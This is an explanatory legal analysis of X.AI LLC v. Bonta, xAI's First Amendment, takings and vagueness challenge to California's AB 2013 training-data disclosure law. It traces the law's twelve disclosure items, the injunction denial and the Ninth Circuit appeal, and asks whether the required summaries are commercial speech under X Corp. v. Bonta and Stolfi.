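# xAI's First Amendment challenge to California's AI training-data disclosure law in the Ninth Circuit

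## What does California's law require, and how did xAI's challenge reach the Ninth Circuit?

In *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, xAI is suing California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court over Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). The law requires developers of generative artificial intelligence, software that produces text, images, video or sound, to publish a summary of the data they used to train it. xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the chatbot Grok, argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to disclose information it wants to keep private. In March 2026 a federal trial judge refused to block the law while the case goes on. On 18 November 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, to overturn that refusal. Popular AI, in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), found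 no published decision as of 28 November.

xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and now goes by the name SpaceXAI. The lawyers in the case still write "xAI".

### What developers must publish

A generative model learns from examples, in a process that users of the finished product do not see. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the usual steps. Engineers first collect datasets, stored collections of anything from a table of addresses to photographs and voicemails. They remove duplicate or incomplete entries, then convert the data into numerical units called tokens. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous number of tokens and learns to predict which one is most likely to come next. Engineers then fine-tune it on smaller, better datasets that people have labeled or chosen for a particular skill.

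California's legislators wanted users to see some information about the data used to train AI products. In *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the data scientists' saying "garbage in, garbage out". It reasoned that Californians did not know which data had gone into which product, so they could not make informed decisions about buying AI products or trading personal information for services. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin wrote the bill. The California Labor Federation and Transparency Coalition.AI supported it and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)*. The governor signed it on 28 September 2024.

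The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) puts the duty on the "developer" of a generative AI system, defined broadly as any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for the public to use. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, and retraining and fine-tuning can both qualify. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model and offers the result to the public can therefore become a developer too. Popular AI points out that the law has no minimum company size and no general exception for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Corporate affiliates and a hospital's medical staff do not count as members of the public, so a hospital that builds a diagnostic tool solely for its own doctors does not owe a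 summary.

The first deadline was 1 January 2026. Since then, a developer has had to post documentation on its own website before making a new system or a substantial modification available to Californians, whether or not users pay. The requirement also covers systems released since 1 January 2022. For xAI, that means every public model since Grok-1, which it first released to a limited audience in November 2023. The company objects that it would have to document even models that consumers have largely stopped using.

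The core of the documentation is a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The California Legislature listed twelve things that it must cover.

| Item | What the summary must cover |
|---|---|
| 1 | Where the datasets came from, or who owns them |
| 2 | How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose |
| 3 | How many data points the datasets contain |
| 4 | What types of data points they contain: the types of labels if the data has labels, its general characteristics if it has none |
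| 5 | Whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data, or whether all of it is in the public domain |
| 6 | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
| 7 | Whether they include personal information, as the state's consumer privacy law defines it |
| 8 | Whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers with individual identities removed |
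| 9 | Whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise changed the data, and to what end |
| 10 | The period of collection, with a notice if collection continues |
| 11 | The dates when the developer first used the datasets |
| 12 | Whether development involved synthetic data, which is artificial data that a developer generates to share statistical features of a real sample |

For item 3, the law lets a developer give general ranges, and estimates for "dynamic" datasets, which keep changing. Under item 12, a developer may explain why it needed synthetic data but does not have to. Items 5 to 8 appear to require only a yes or no, but the law does not specify this, and xAI complains that it cannot tell whether a yes or no on intellectual property would satisfy the state.

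A developer does not have to hand over the datasets themselves or its source code, or publish a searchable list of works. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary might give her a source and a collection period to look into, but it would not directly answer her question.

The law is much less clear about how much a developer must write. The phrase "including, but not limited to" comes before the twelve items, so, read literally, the summary may have to cover more than those items. Nearly the same words come before the summary requirement, so the documentation may have to include more than the summary. The legislature did not define "high-level", "dataset" or "data point". The general duty covers data that the developer used "to train" a system, which includes testing, validating and fine-tuning, while the summary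 covers datasets used in the system's "development". xAI reads "development" as the broader term, because a company may gather and examine far more data than it trains on. It told the court that it could not know whether a summary must run to "100 words or 100 pages".

Developers have so far described their training data in general terms. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's posted disclosure groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's posted disclosure also lists broad groups of sources.

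### Exemptions and enforcement

A developer does not have to provide a summary for a system whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity. Legislators borrowed that phrase from the consumer privacy law, where it covers such work as detecting security incidents and resisting fraud. The law also exempts systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and systems that are developed for national security, military or defense purposes and supplied only to a federal entity. A general chatbot that also detects fraud has more than one purpose, so it does not qualify for the security exemption, and a model that both the Pentagon and the public can use does not qualify for the defense exemption. The exemptions are too narrow to cover Grok or its main competitors.

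xAI nonetheless makes a good deal of the exemptions. It takes them as a sign that California knows the information is valuable and confidential. It also calls them viewpoint discrimination, on the theory that the state lets developers of security, aviation and military models keep quiet while it makes developers of, for instance, creative-writing models talk. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, considered this argument weak, because an exemption that turns on a system's purpose does not obviously favor one content or viewpoint over another. That seems right. A company that builds an autopilot holds no particular opinion by doing so, and the exemption would cover it whatever its opinions were.

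AB 2013 has no penalty clause. The state would likely enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general sue businesses for unlawful practices, including violations of other laws. Popular AI found references to the Unfair Competition Law in an Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, and a budget request in which the state Justice Department sought money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law run up to $2,500 for each violation, and a court can order the business to change its conduct. The state would have a simple case against a developer that posts nothing. If a developer posts a disclosure with little detail, the dispute will be over whether it is adequate, and a court will have only the words "high-level summary" and the twelve items to guide its decision.

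### xAI's three claims

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, in the federal district court for the Central District of California. It described AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its own disclosure carries the date of 30 December. xAI told the court that it had published this document as a precaution, that it was high-level and limited, and that it gave away no trade secrets. Its stated fear is that California will find the disclosure insufficient and demand more. The practical dispute is therefore about detail, since xAI has already published a summary of some kind.

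xAI argues that the law violates three parts of the Constitution. Under the First Amendment, it argues that the state is compelling it to speak, which no government may do without adequate justification. Its second claim relies on the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets, a form of property that loses its value when published, and that California offers no payment for the loss. Finally, xAI argues that the law is too vague under the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause, which requires that people be able to tell what a law demands of them and that officials not be free to enforce it as they please.

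xAI's injunction motion put the property claim first and gave it more than twice as many pages as the speech claim. The speech claim has still drawn most of the outside attention because its consequences reach furthest. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says that a ruling for xAI on property or vagueness could bring down AB 2013 but would probably threaten other AI transparency laws less. A ruling that struck the law down under the strictest First Amendment test could endanger almost any disclosure law, including laws unrelated to AI.

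xAI attacks the law mostly "as applied", which means it asks the court to find the law invalid in xAI's own circumstances. A facial challenge, by contrast, is a claim that a law is invalid in general. According to the motion, the speech and property claims are as-applied only, while the vagueness claim is both. The trial judge treated the vagueness claim as purely as-applied as well, and that cost xAI some of its examples. It had asked, for instance, whether a developer must document a system that it licensed from somebody else, and the judge declined to consider the point because xAI had not alleged that it had any such system.

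### Why the First Amendment protects silence

The First Amendment forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that ban to the states. The Supreme Court has long held that this freedom includes the right to say nothing. New Hampshire prosecuted George Maynard, a Jehovah's Witness, for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plate, and in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) the Court ruled that the state could not make him display a message he rejected.

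AB 2013 requires facts rather than an expression of belief like a motto, so xAI relies on two later decisions. *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988) concerned a law that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of their collections had reached charities. The Court struck down the requirement even though the figure was true and donors might well have wanted it, reasoning that forcing a speaker to add something changes the speech. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Court held that Massachusetts could not make the private organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade include a group whose message they did not wish to carry. xAI quotes the Court's statement in that case that a speaker's right to choose what to say extends to "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid".

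But in the same passage of *Hurley*, the Court set commercial advertising apart and acknowledged that a state may at times require businesses to provide purely factual and uncontroversial information. Without that allowance, ingredient lists, drug warnings and financial disclosures would be constitutionally suspect. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the nonprofit filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. xAI instead compares itself to the fundraisers in *Riley*, which leads to a different legal test.

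### The three tests

To decide whether a disclosure law is valid, courts first classify the speech and the law, then apply the test for that class, and the classification often determines the outcome.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a state to pass. It is the usual one for a content-based law, which regulates speech according to its subject or message. The state has to prove two things:

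- the law serves a compelling government interest, meaning one of the highest importance;
- the law is narrowly tailored to that interest, so that no less restrictive means would serve it as well.

Courts presume that content-based laws are invalid, and few survive. xAI argues that AB 2013 is content-based because it dictates the subject developers must speak about. It also argues that the law is viewpoint-based, both because of its exemptions and because some of the bill's supporters hoped disclosure would expose bias in AI systems.

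The rules loosen for commercial speech, which at its core is speech that proposes a commercial transaction. How far the category extends beyond advertisements is in dispute in this case. The general test for laws that regulate it comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which the Supreme Court threw out a New York ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. Lawyers call it a form of intermediate scrutiny. It has four parts:

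- the speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading, since otherwise the First Amendment does not protect it at all;
- the government's interest is substantial;
- the law directly advances that interest;
- the law reaches no further than reasonably necessary to serve it.

A "substantial" interest is easier to show than a "compelling" one. The law can also fit that interest more loosely, because it need not be the least restrictive means of serving it.

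For some compelled disclosures there is a still more lenient test, which takes its name from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and on that point the Supreme Court sided with Ohio. It reasoned that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding accurate facts about the terms of a service. As courts now state the test, a disclosure requirement has to meet all of these conditions:

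- the information is purely factual;
- it is uncontroversial;
- the requirement bears a reasonable relation to a substantial government interest;
- the requirement is not unjustified, so the harm it addresses must be more than hypothetical;
- it is not unduly burdensome, for instance by drowning out what the speaker wants to say.

Under *Zauderer*, a law needs only a reasonable connection to the state's aim. It doesn't have to advance that aim directly, and the state doesn't have to consider narrower alternatives, which is why California's allies want this test. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) for a relaxed standard for laws that help accurate information about commercial products to circulate. Its support carries some weight because the institute exists to defend the First Amendment and here sides with the government.

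AB 2013 requires developers to post their summaries whether or not they advertise, and even if they give the product away. The two commercial-speech tests developed around advertising, so the courts have to decide how well they apply to a law like this.

### The injunction and the appeal

On 16 January 2026, xAI asked the district court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would stop California from enforcing AB 2013 while the lawsuit proceeds. As xAI described the test, it had to show that it was likely to succeed on the merits, that it faced irreparable injury without the order, that this injury outweighed the harm to the state from delayed enforcement, and that the order was in the public interest.

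In a constitutional case, a preliminary injunction depends almost entirely on the first of these factors, likely success on the merits. Courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable, and they see little public interest in enforcing an unconstitutional law. A plaintiff that shows a likely violation has therefore shown most of what the other factors require. xAI can also argue that a trade secret cannot be made secret again once disclosed, and that it could not recover its compliance costs from the state afterwards. Under an alternative Ninth Circuit standard, "serious questions" on the merits are enough if the balance of hardships tips sharply toward the plaintiff. xAI did not invoke that standard in its motion.

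California filed its opposition on 2 February. According to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026), the state argued that AB 2013 requires only factual and commercial information, does not make developers reveal trade secrets, and gives them enough guidance. xAI replied on 9 February, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, and the hearing, which xAI's motion had set for 23 February, took place later that month.

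Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March. His ruling, excerpted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, is more guarded than that headline suggests. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied the *Central Hudson* test. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning under that test, but an injunction requires a likelihood. He also found the record too limited to show that the vagueness claim was likely to succeed, though he said later evidence might change the result. xAI could still win on either claim at the end of the case.

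Parties in federal court must normally wait for a final judgment before they appeal, but they can appeal the denial of a preliminary injunction immediately. xAI did so in the Ninth Circuit (No. 26-1591). The company filed its opening brief in mid-May and called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as quoted in Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). California responded on 15 July, arguing that facts which help consumers choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed friend-of-the-court briefs for the state on 22 July, and xAI filed its reply on 4 September.

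A panel of the court heard argument on 18 November. The appeal concerns only the temporary order. If xAI wins, California may have to hold off enforcement while the case continues. If it loses, it can still go back to the district court and try to prove its claims on a fuller record. The opinion could matter far beyond that order, because the panel may have to decide which First Amendment test applies, and its holding would bind district judges throughout the circuit. Bernal has paused the proceedings in his court until the appeal is over. Popular AI notes that the duty to publish remains in force.

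## Are training-data summaries commercial speech?

If the summaries are not commercial speech, California cannot use either of the two easier tests and will have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which would probably end its defense. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit decided that another set of reports that California required was non-commercial speech, and the state did not argue that its law could survive strict scrutiny.

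xAI reaches strict scrutiny in two steps. It argues that AB 2013 regulates speech by content and viewpoint, which normally triggers the strictest test, and that the summaries fall outside the exception for commercial speech.

### Content and viewpoint

xAI argues that AB 2013 is content-based because it dictates what developers must talk about. Its injunction motion relied on *Riley*, the fundraisers' case, and on *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). In *NIFLA*, California had ordered pregnancy centers, most of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court called the requirement content-based because it altered what the centers said. xAI told the trial court that the notice had "triggered strict scrutiny", which overstates the decision. The Court left the level of scrutiny open because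 it thought the notice failed even intermediate scrutiny.

California loses little by conceding that the law is content-based. Every disclosure law prescribes a subject, and a rule that cereal boxes must state their sugar content is content-based in the same sense. Courts uphold such rules because they treat the required information as commercial speech. xAI can therefore win on this argument only if the summaries are not commercial speech.

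The viewpoint argument would help xAI more if it succeeded, because courts distrust laws that favor a viewpoint, even when the speech is commercial. It rests on the law's exemptions and a few words in a Senate floor analysis, the summary that legislative staff prepare before a vote. xAI presented the analysis's phrase "identify and mitigate biases" as the law's purpose, and its reference to "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases" as California's opinion of developers' data. xAI reasoned that a model's conclusions come from its training data, so a state that exposes the data is indirectly trying to change the model's output.

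Judge Bernal traced the second phrase to the California Labor Federation, which had supported the bill. According to the excerpts of his ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy, no legislator had used the phrase and it does not appear in the statute. He found nothing in the law's wording to suggest that California was trying to influence models' outputs. He accepted that some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they suspect of political bias, but he thought they were entitled to do so.

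xAI's own precedents point the same way. It cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug marketers from using pharmacies' prescription records. Vermont's legislators had written into the act itself that the marketers' message was too one-sided. AB 2013 contains nothing like that, and a developer must answer the same twelve items whatever the slant of its data. xAI also cited *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. Those laws would have changed what the platforms published, whereas Grok can give exactly the same answers after xAI posts a summary.

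The phrase about identifying and mitigating biases is better evidence for xAI, because California still argues on appeal that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases or limitations might come from, according to Popular AI. But a biased model may be one that works badly for some patients or job applicants because few people like them appear in its data. Helping customers notice that is different from promoting one side of a political argument. On this evidence the viewpoint claim is weak, so to get strict scrutiny xAI needs to show that the summaries are not commercial speech.

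### The Supreme Court's definitions

Commercial speech is, at its core, an offer such as "I will sell you this drug at this price", and *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) concerned how far the category extends beyond such offers. Youngs made condoms and wanted to mail out advertising, including pamphlets that discussed venereal disease and family planning as well as its products, but a federal law banned unsolicited mail that advertised contraceptives.

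The Court looked at three features of the pamphlets:

- they were advertisements;
- they referred to a specific product;
- Youngs had an economic motive for mailing them.

The Court concluded that no single feature made the pamphlets commercial speech, but that the combination did. It still struck down the mailing ban. *Bolger* helps California because the Court treated the pamphlets as commercial speech even though they plainly did more than propose a sale. It also helps xAI, because an AB 2013 summary has only one of the three features. The summary refers to a specific product, but it is not an advertisement, and a developer posts it because the law requires it.

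In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a federal program violated a mushroom grower's rights by making it pay for generic mushroom advertisements over its objection. The Court wrote in passing that commercial speech is "usually defined as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology objects that xAI, in its opening brief to the Ninth Circuit, left out "usually" and said the Court had "defined" commercial speech this way. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) also omits the word. The company filed that brief at the Supreme Court in March to support a challenge to *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's ruling on drug-price reports.

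The complaint is fair, because a definition that "usually" holds has exceptions. But the word does not identify them, and xAI can cite other Supreme Court decisions, from 1989 and 1993, that describe the proposal of a transaction as the test for commercial speech without saying "usually". The dispute over *United Foods* shows only that the Court has left room for some speech beyond advertisements to count as commercial. The Ninth Circuit has its own precedents on how much speech that includes.

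xAI's opening brief also argued that the company has no economic motive to make the disclosures and would rather not make them. Legal Advocates answers that this "proves too much". A drug company has no economic reason to publicize dangerous interactions, and a food producer gains nothing by announcing saturated fat. That is a good answer. If a disclosure were commercial only when the company wanted to make it, a state could use the easier tests only for laws it did not need.

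In its Supreme Court brief, xAI made the more basic objection that the relaxed rules exist for speech a business has chosen to engage in. A state may restrict an advertisement or require an addition that keeps it from misleading people, xAI argued. But when the business is saying nothing, there is no commercial speech to regulate, and the state is "just compelling speech". xAI also argued that if Oregon had banned drug companies from explaining their prices to the public, the Ninth Circuit would surely have applied strict scrutiny, so it should have done the same when Oregon ordered them to explain.

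This argument is attractive for explanations of price, which can become political, but less convincing for facts about what a product contains. Congress once banned brewers from printing alcohol content on beer labels. When Coors challenged the ban, everyone involved agreed that the labels were commercial speech, and in *Rubin v. Coors Brewing* (1995) the Supreme Court applied *Central Hudson*'s intermediate scrutiny and struck down the ban. If xAI is right that bans and commands deserve equal treatment, a command to tell customers what is in a product should also receive intermediate scrutiny.

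Legal Advocates goes further and questions whether a company has much interest in silence. It relies on the law professor Robert Post, who argued in 2000 that the Constitution protects commercial speech for the sake of the audience. On that theory, requiring a company to supply accurate information serves the First Amendment's purpose. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about advertisers in *Zauderer*. But the Court has never said that a business that stays silent has no rights, and xAI can quote language to the contrary from *Hurley*.

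### X Corp. v. Bonta

The Ninth Circuit decision that helps xAI most came from a case brought by another of Musk's companies. X Corp., which runs the social network X, challenged a California law called AB 587. It required large social media companies to send the state a report twice a year on their terms of service and how they enforced them. The companies had to say whether, and if so how, their terms defined and dealt with five kinds of content:

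- hate speech or racism;
- extremism or radicalization;
- disinformation or misinformation;
- harassment;
- foreign political interference.

They also had to give statistics on the posts they had flagged in each category. A trial judge refused to block the law, as Bernal later refused to block AB 2013, and X Corp. appealed. Three Ninth Circuit judges sided with the company in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* excerpts the opinion at length.

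Smith first found that the category reports did not meet the usual definition of commercial speech. He wrote that the circuit had recognized limited exceptions for targeted solicitations, contract negotiations and warnings on retail products, because all of them communicate the terms of an actual or potential transaction. The category reports went further, he reasoned, because they would reveal what a company *believed* about its terms, including whether certain kinds of speech deserved to be defined and banned.

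He then found at least two of the *Bolger* factors missing, because the reports were not advertisements and the companies had no economic motive in their content. Smith called the factors "important guideposts", though they did not decide the case by themselves. His last reason, the most important one for xAI, was that a platform's existing terms and policies might well be commercial speech, but its "opinions about and reasons for those policies" were different in kind. A company that says whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation is taking a position in a political argument.

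California had defended AB 587 as a transparency measure about a product. Smith asked, "transparency into what?" If the state could make any business activity commercial by calling for openness about it, he reasoned, almost every compelled disclosure would qualify for easier review, however political. He also rejected the trial judge's suggestion that speech is commercial if it is directed at potential customers and may affect their decision to use the service. He gave the example of a law requiring a platform to disclose its managers' political affiliations, which some customers would care about but nobody would consider commercial speech.

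The reports therefore faced strict scrutiny, and the court found them likely to fail it because the state had less intrusive options. A company could, for instance, disclose whether it moderated a category without having to define it. (The judges were careful not to promise that such a law would be valid either.)

xAI argues that AB 2013 belongs in the same class. Both laws make a technology company explain its practices in a format the state has chosen, for the declared benefit of consumers. The subjects are nevertheless far apart. California picked the five categories in AB 587 from some of the most divisive questions in American politics. The twelve items in AB 2013 consist mostly of sources, sizes, dates, licenses and types of data. A company that states that it began collecting data in 2023 has taken no side in anything.

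### Stolfi

A year later, a different Ninth Circuit panel shifted the law in California's favor. *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) concerned Oregon's House Bill 4005, which required drug manufacturers to report information about certain drugs to a state agency, including how and why they had set their prices. The agency published what it received, except for confidential trade secrets. The industry's trade association argued that Oregon was compelling speech, but the panel upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny.

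The panel admitted that the reports did not fit the traditional definitions of commercial speech. A company that files a government report is not proposing a sale, and asking about its economic motive makes little sense because the law requires it to file. The judges explained that the doctrine grew out of advertising cases and that its tests were built for businesses that choose to speak to the public. They called those tests "inapt" for compulsory reporting and instead considered what the reports did.

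The panel treated the reports as commercial speech for three reasons. They contained "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market, they served consumers' interest in the free flow of commercial information, and, as Legal Advocates quotes the opinion, they had "no independent expressive meaning", which separated them from statements on politics, religion or other matters of opinion. The panel also rejected the argument from motive, noting that courts commonly treat product disclosures as commercial speech even when they damage the company making them.

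xAI's Supreme Court brief describes the ruling as very broad. As the company tells it, the panel made no exception for trade secrets, for information that touches on controversial public policy, or for a company's "internal decisionmaking". It adds that the panel's test is circular, because anything a customer might find useful improves the flow of commercial information by definition. Consumers would love to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, or whether a car manufacturer privately prefers a rival's SUV. If usefulness is all that counts, xAI argues, then commercial speech is whatever a company that makes products knows.

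At least one judge seems to have had similar worries. xAI quotes passages, apparently from a dissent, that appear with the ruling in the appendix to the drug companies' petition. In them, the judge borrowed the language of *X Corp.* to object that manufacturers had to recast their pricing strategies "in language prescribed by Oregon", and complained that the majority's approach had "no clear limiting principle".

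The worry is reasonable, but some of xAI's examples would fail the panel's test. One, an opinion about a competitor's car, has expressive meaning. Another, the working hours of junior bankers at Goldman Sachs, is information about an employer and tells a client little about any particular product. Smith's hypothetical law on managers' political affiliations would fail for both reasons. The Hermès example is harder to dismiss because a shop's terms for selling a bag look a lot like information about a transaction.

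xAI's description of *Stolfi* also causes it trouble in its own appeal. An earlier panel's ruling binds later three-judge panels unless a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges or the Supreme Court overturns it. The more widely *Stolfi* reaches, the more surely it reaches AB 2013. xAI wants the Supreme Court to remove the precedent, but in the meantime it has to persuade the Ninth Circuit that the precedent does not cover its case.

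xAI tries to distinguish *Stolfi* by pointing to the audience. Oregon's law required manufacturers to report to an agency, while AB 2013 requires developers to publish directly. Legal Advocates replies that Oregon's agency passed the information on to the public anyway. xAI's distinction has some logic, because the *Stolfi* panel set the traditional tests aside partly on the ground that they were made for speech to a public audience, which a website has. But the panel also relied on the fact that the companies were legally obliged to speak, and that is equally true under AB 2013. It would also be odd if a report to a government office were commercial speech and a notice written for customers were not. The difference in audience matters more to xAI's property claim, since Oregon had a way to withhold trade secrets and California's law has none.

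A difference of subject matter may help xAI more. *Stolfi* concerned price, which is a term of the sale, unlike the origin of a training dataset. Legal Advocates quotes the panel's phrase "product-specific economic information" in full when describing the case, but replaces "economic" with an ellipsis when applying the phrase to AB 2013. It leaves out this inconvenient word after pointing out that xAI had dropped "usually". The omission doesn't defeat the argument, because the retail product warnings that Smith accepted as commercial speech contain no economic information either. But a panel would have to extend *Stolfi* from a product's price to its composition.

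Legal Advocates argues that if the Supreme Court discarded *Stolfi*, California could rely instead on two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2019. In one, the court declined to block Berkeley's rule that cell phone retailers give customers notices about exposure to radio waves. In the other, the court ruled against San Francisco because it found that the city's required warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks were probably too burdensome to be valid. The court still analyzed both messages as compelled commercial speech. Because those messages appeared in a shop or on an advertisement, close to a transaction, the two decisions would help California less than *Stolfi* does.

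### Judge Bernal's answer

Bernal followed *Stolfi*. He reasoned that the Ninth Circuit had allowed compelled disclosures that proposed no transaction, as long as they informed the parties to an actual or potential transaction about it. He wrote that AB 2013 did "precisely" that by letting people compare xAI's model with others on the market. He gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical or scientific data before relying on it for that purpose, and he saw nothing political in wanting to know this.

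This formula is looser than Smith's in *X Corp.*, which referred to speech that communicates the *terms* of a transaction. The wording Bernal took from *Stolfi* requires only that speech communicate *information about* the transaction. The source of a dataset is easily information that bears on whether to use Grok, though few people would call it a term on which they use it.

In the appeal brief that MLex quotes, California makes nearly the same argument for its label "classic commercial speech". An argument this broad conflicts with *X Corp.*, where the court refused to define commercial speech by whether information may play a role in a customer's choice. "Classic" is also an exaggeration, because the *Stolfi* panel had to explain why the classic tests did not fit.

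The state's position is sound only if two further conditions from *Stolfi* are met. The information must describe the product itself, and supplying it must not require the company to express an opinion. Bernal's medical example meets both conditions, but he said less about whether all twelve items do. He did not need to go through them, because he asked only whether xAI had shown it was likely to prove that the law regulated non-commercial speech, and he concluded that it had not.

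### An ingredient list or a statement of opinion?

Besides ingredient labels, Legal Advocates compares the summaries to other small print on packages: alcohol content, the country a cut of meat came from, and the inactive ingredients in a pill. None of these proposes a sale, and many manufacturers would leave them off if they could. Buyers can use them to learn what went into a product and decide whether it matters.

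xAI has used the comparison too. At the February hearing its lawyer likened training data to ingredients while defending the company's trade secrets, according to Legal Advocates, which says that xAI "cannot have it both ways". In its Supreme Court brief xAI called its training process its "secret sauce" and put its data in the same sentence as Coca-Cola's secret formula. The two positions are not strictly contradictory. Coca-Cola prints its ingredients on every can and keeps the formula to itself, so a product can have a public list and a secret recipe. Whether AB 2013 asks for the list or the recipe is important for the property claim. For the speech claim, either comparison hurts xAI, because a recipe is no more a statement of opinion than a list is.

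The analogy to food labels has limits, because a food label is on the package when somebody buys it, while a developer must post its summary even for models that are free and for older models that few people still use. The lack of a price probably doesn't matter much, since the *X Corp.* court thought a social media platform's terms of service might be commercial speech, and most people use such platforms without paying. The older models are a better point for xAI, because a summary for a chatbot that nobody is considering informs no actual or potential transaction, or at most a very unlikely one.

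xAI's strongest material is in the two items that ask about purpose. Under item 2, a developer must describe how its datasets "further the intended purpose" of the system. Under item 9, it must state whether it cleaned or modified the data, including the intended purpose of that work "in relation to" the system. These items ask why, and *X Corp.* treated a company's reasons for its policies as something different from the policies.

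Legal Advocates replies that there is "no controversy around why developers clean data". That is true of much of the work. Developers delete duplicates to avoid wasting computing power, and they add collections of computer programs so that their models write better code. Disclosing these reasons reveals nothing about a developer's politics.

Other data cleaning involves the kind of judgments that troubled the court in *X Corp.* Suppose a developer removes web pages it regards as racist, or drops a news site it considers unreliable. To explain the purpose fully, the developer would have to say what it counts as racism or unreliable news. Another developer might keep the same pages because it thinks its competitors filter too much. Either explanation would express a view on a disputed public question, and a legislature that demanded these details would be asking for something close to the AB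 587 reports.

But AB 2013 does not clearly demand them. It names no category of content and does not require a developer to define anything, so a developer could write that it filtered out "low-quality and harmful material" to make the system more useful and safer. That sentence is vague, but it describes a function, and the words "in relation to the artificial intelligence system or service" suggest that the legislature was asking about function. xAI acknowledged this possibility in its motion, where it said it could not tell whether item 2 required its internal strategy for valuing individual datasets or whether it could "simply state" that the data made its models more effective.

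If the simple answer is enough, both items ask for facts about how the product works. If California demands disclosure of internal strategy, xAI still has to overcome *Stolfi*, where the panel treated a manufacturer's account of how it had set its prices as commercial speech. An explanation of business reasons can therefore be commercial speech. The Fifth Circuit took a similar view in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), which Legal Advocates cites. That case involved a federal rule requiring public companies to disclose why they were buying back their own shares. The court rejected the argument that the rule unconstitutionally compelled speech, though it later threw out the rule on other grounds.

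The two Ninth Circuit precedents can thus be reconciled if the test is what a company is explaining, so that its reasons for a price are commercial speech but its reasons for calling a post hate speech are not. On that reading, ten of the twelve items look like commercial speech, and so do most honest answers to the other two. The risk for California comes from enforcement. If the attorney general rejected a general description and demanded to know which viewpoints a developer had filtered out and why, xAI's comparison with *X Corp.* would become much stronger. The attorney general had done nothing of that sort when xAI sued, and xAI's summary remains as general as the company chose to make it.

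### The climate-disclosure appeal

California is also defending two larger disclosure laws in the Ninth Circuit. Senate Bill 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Senate Bill 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report the financial risks they face from climate change and what they are doing about them. In its *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the court to overturn Judge Otis D. Wright II's refusal to block the laws. The defendants include Bonta and officials of the California Air Resources Board, which administers the laws.

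In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked the climate-risk law while it considered the appeal, but let the emissions law stand. The first risk reports were due on 1 January 2026 and the first emissions reports only later that year, so companies needed relief from the climate-risk law more urgently. That is a simpler explanation for the different treatment than a distinction between judgments and numbers, which would help xAI with the purpose items and California with the rest. A temporary order of this kind also doesn't settle whether the reports are commercial speech. Legal Advocates cited no ruling from the appeal when it filed its brief on AB 2013 in July 2026.

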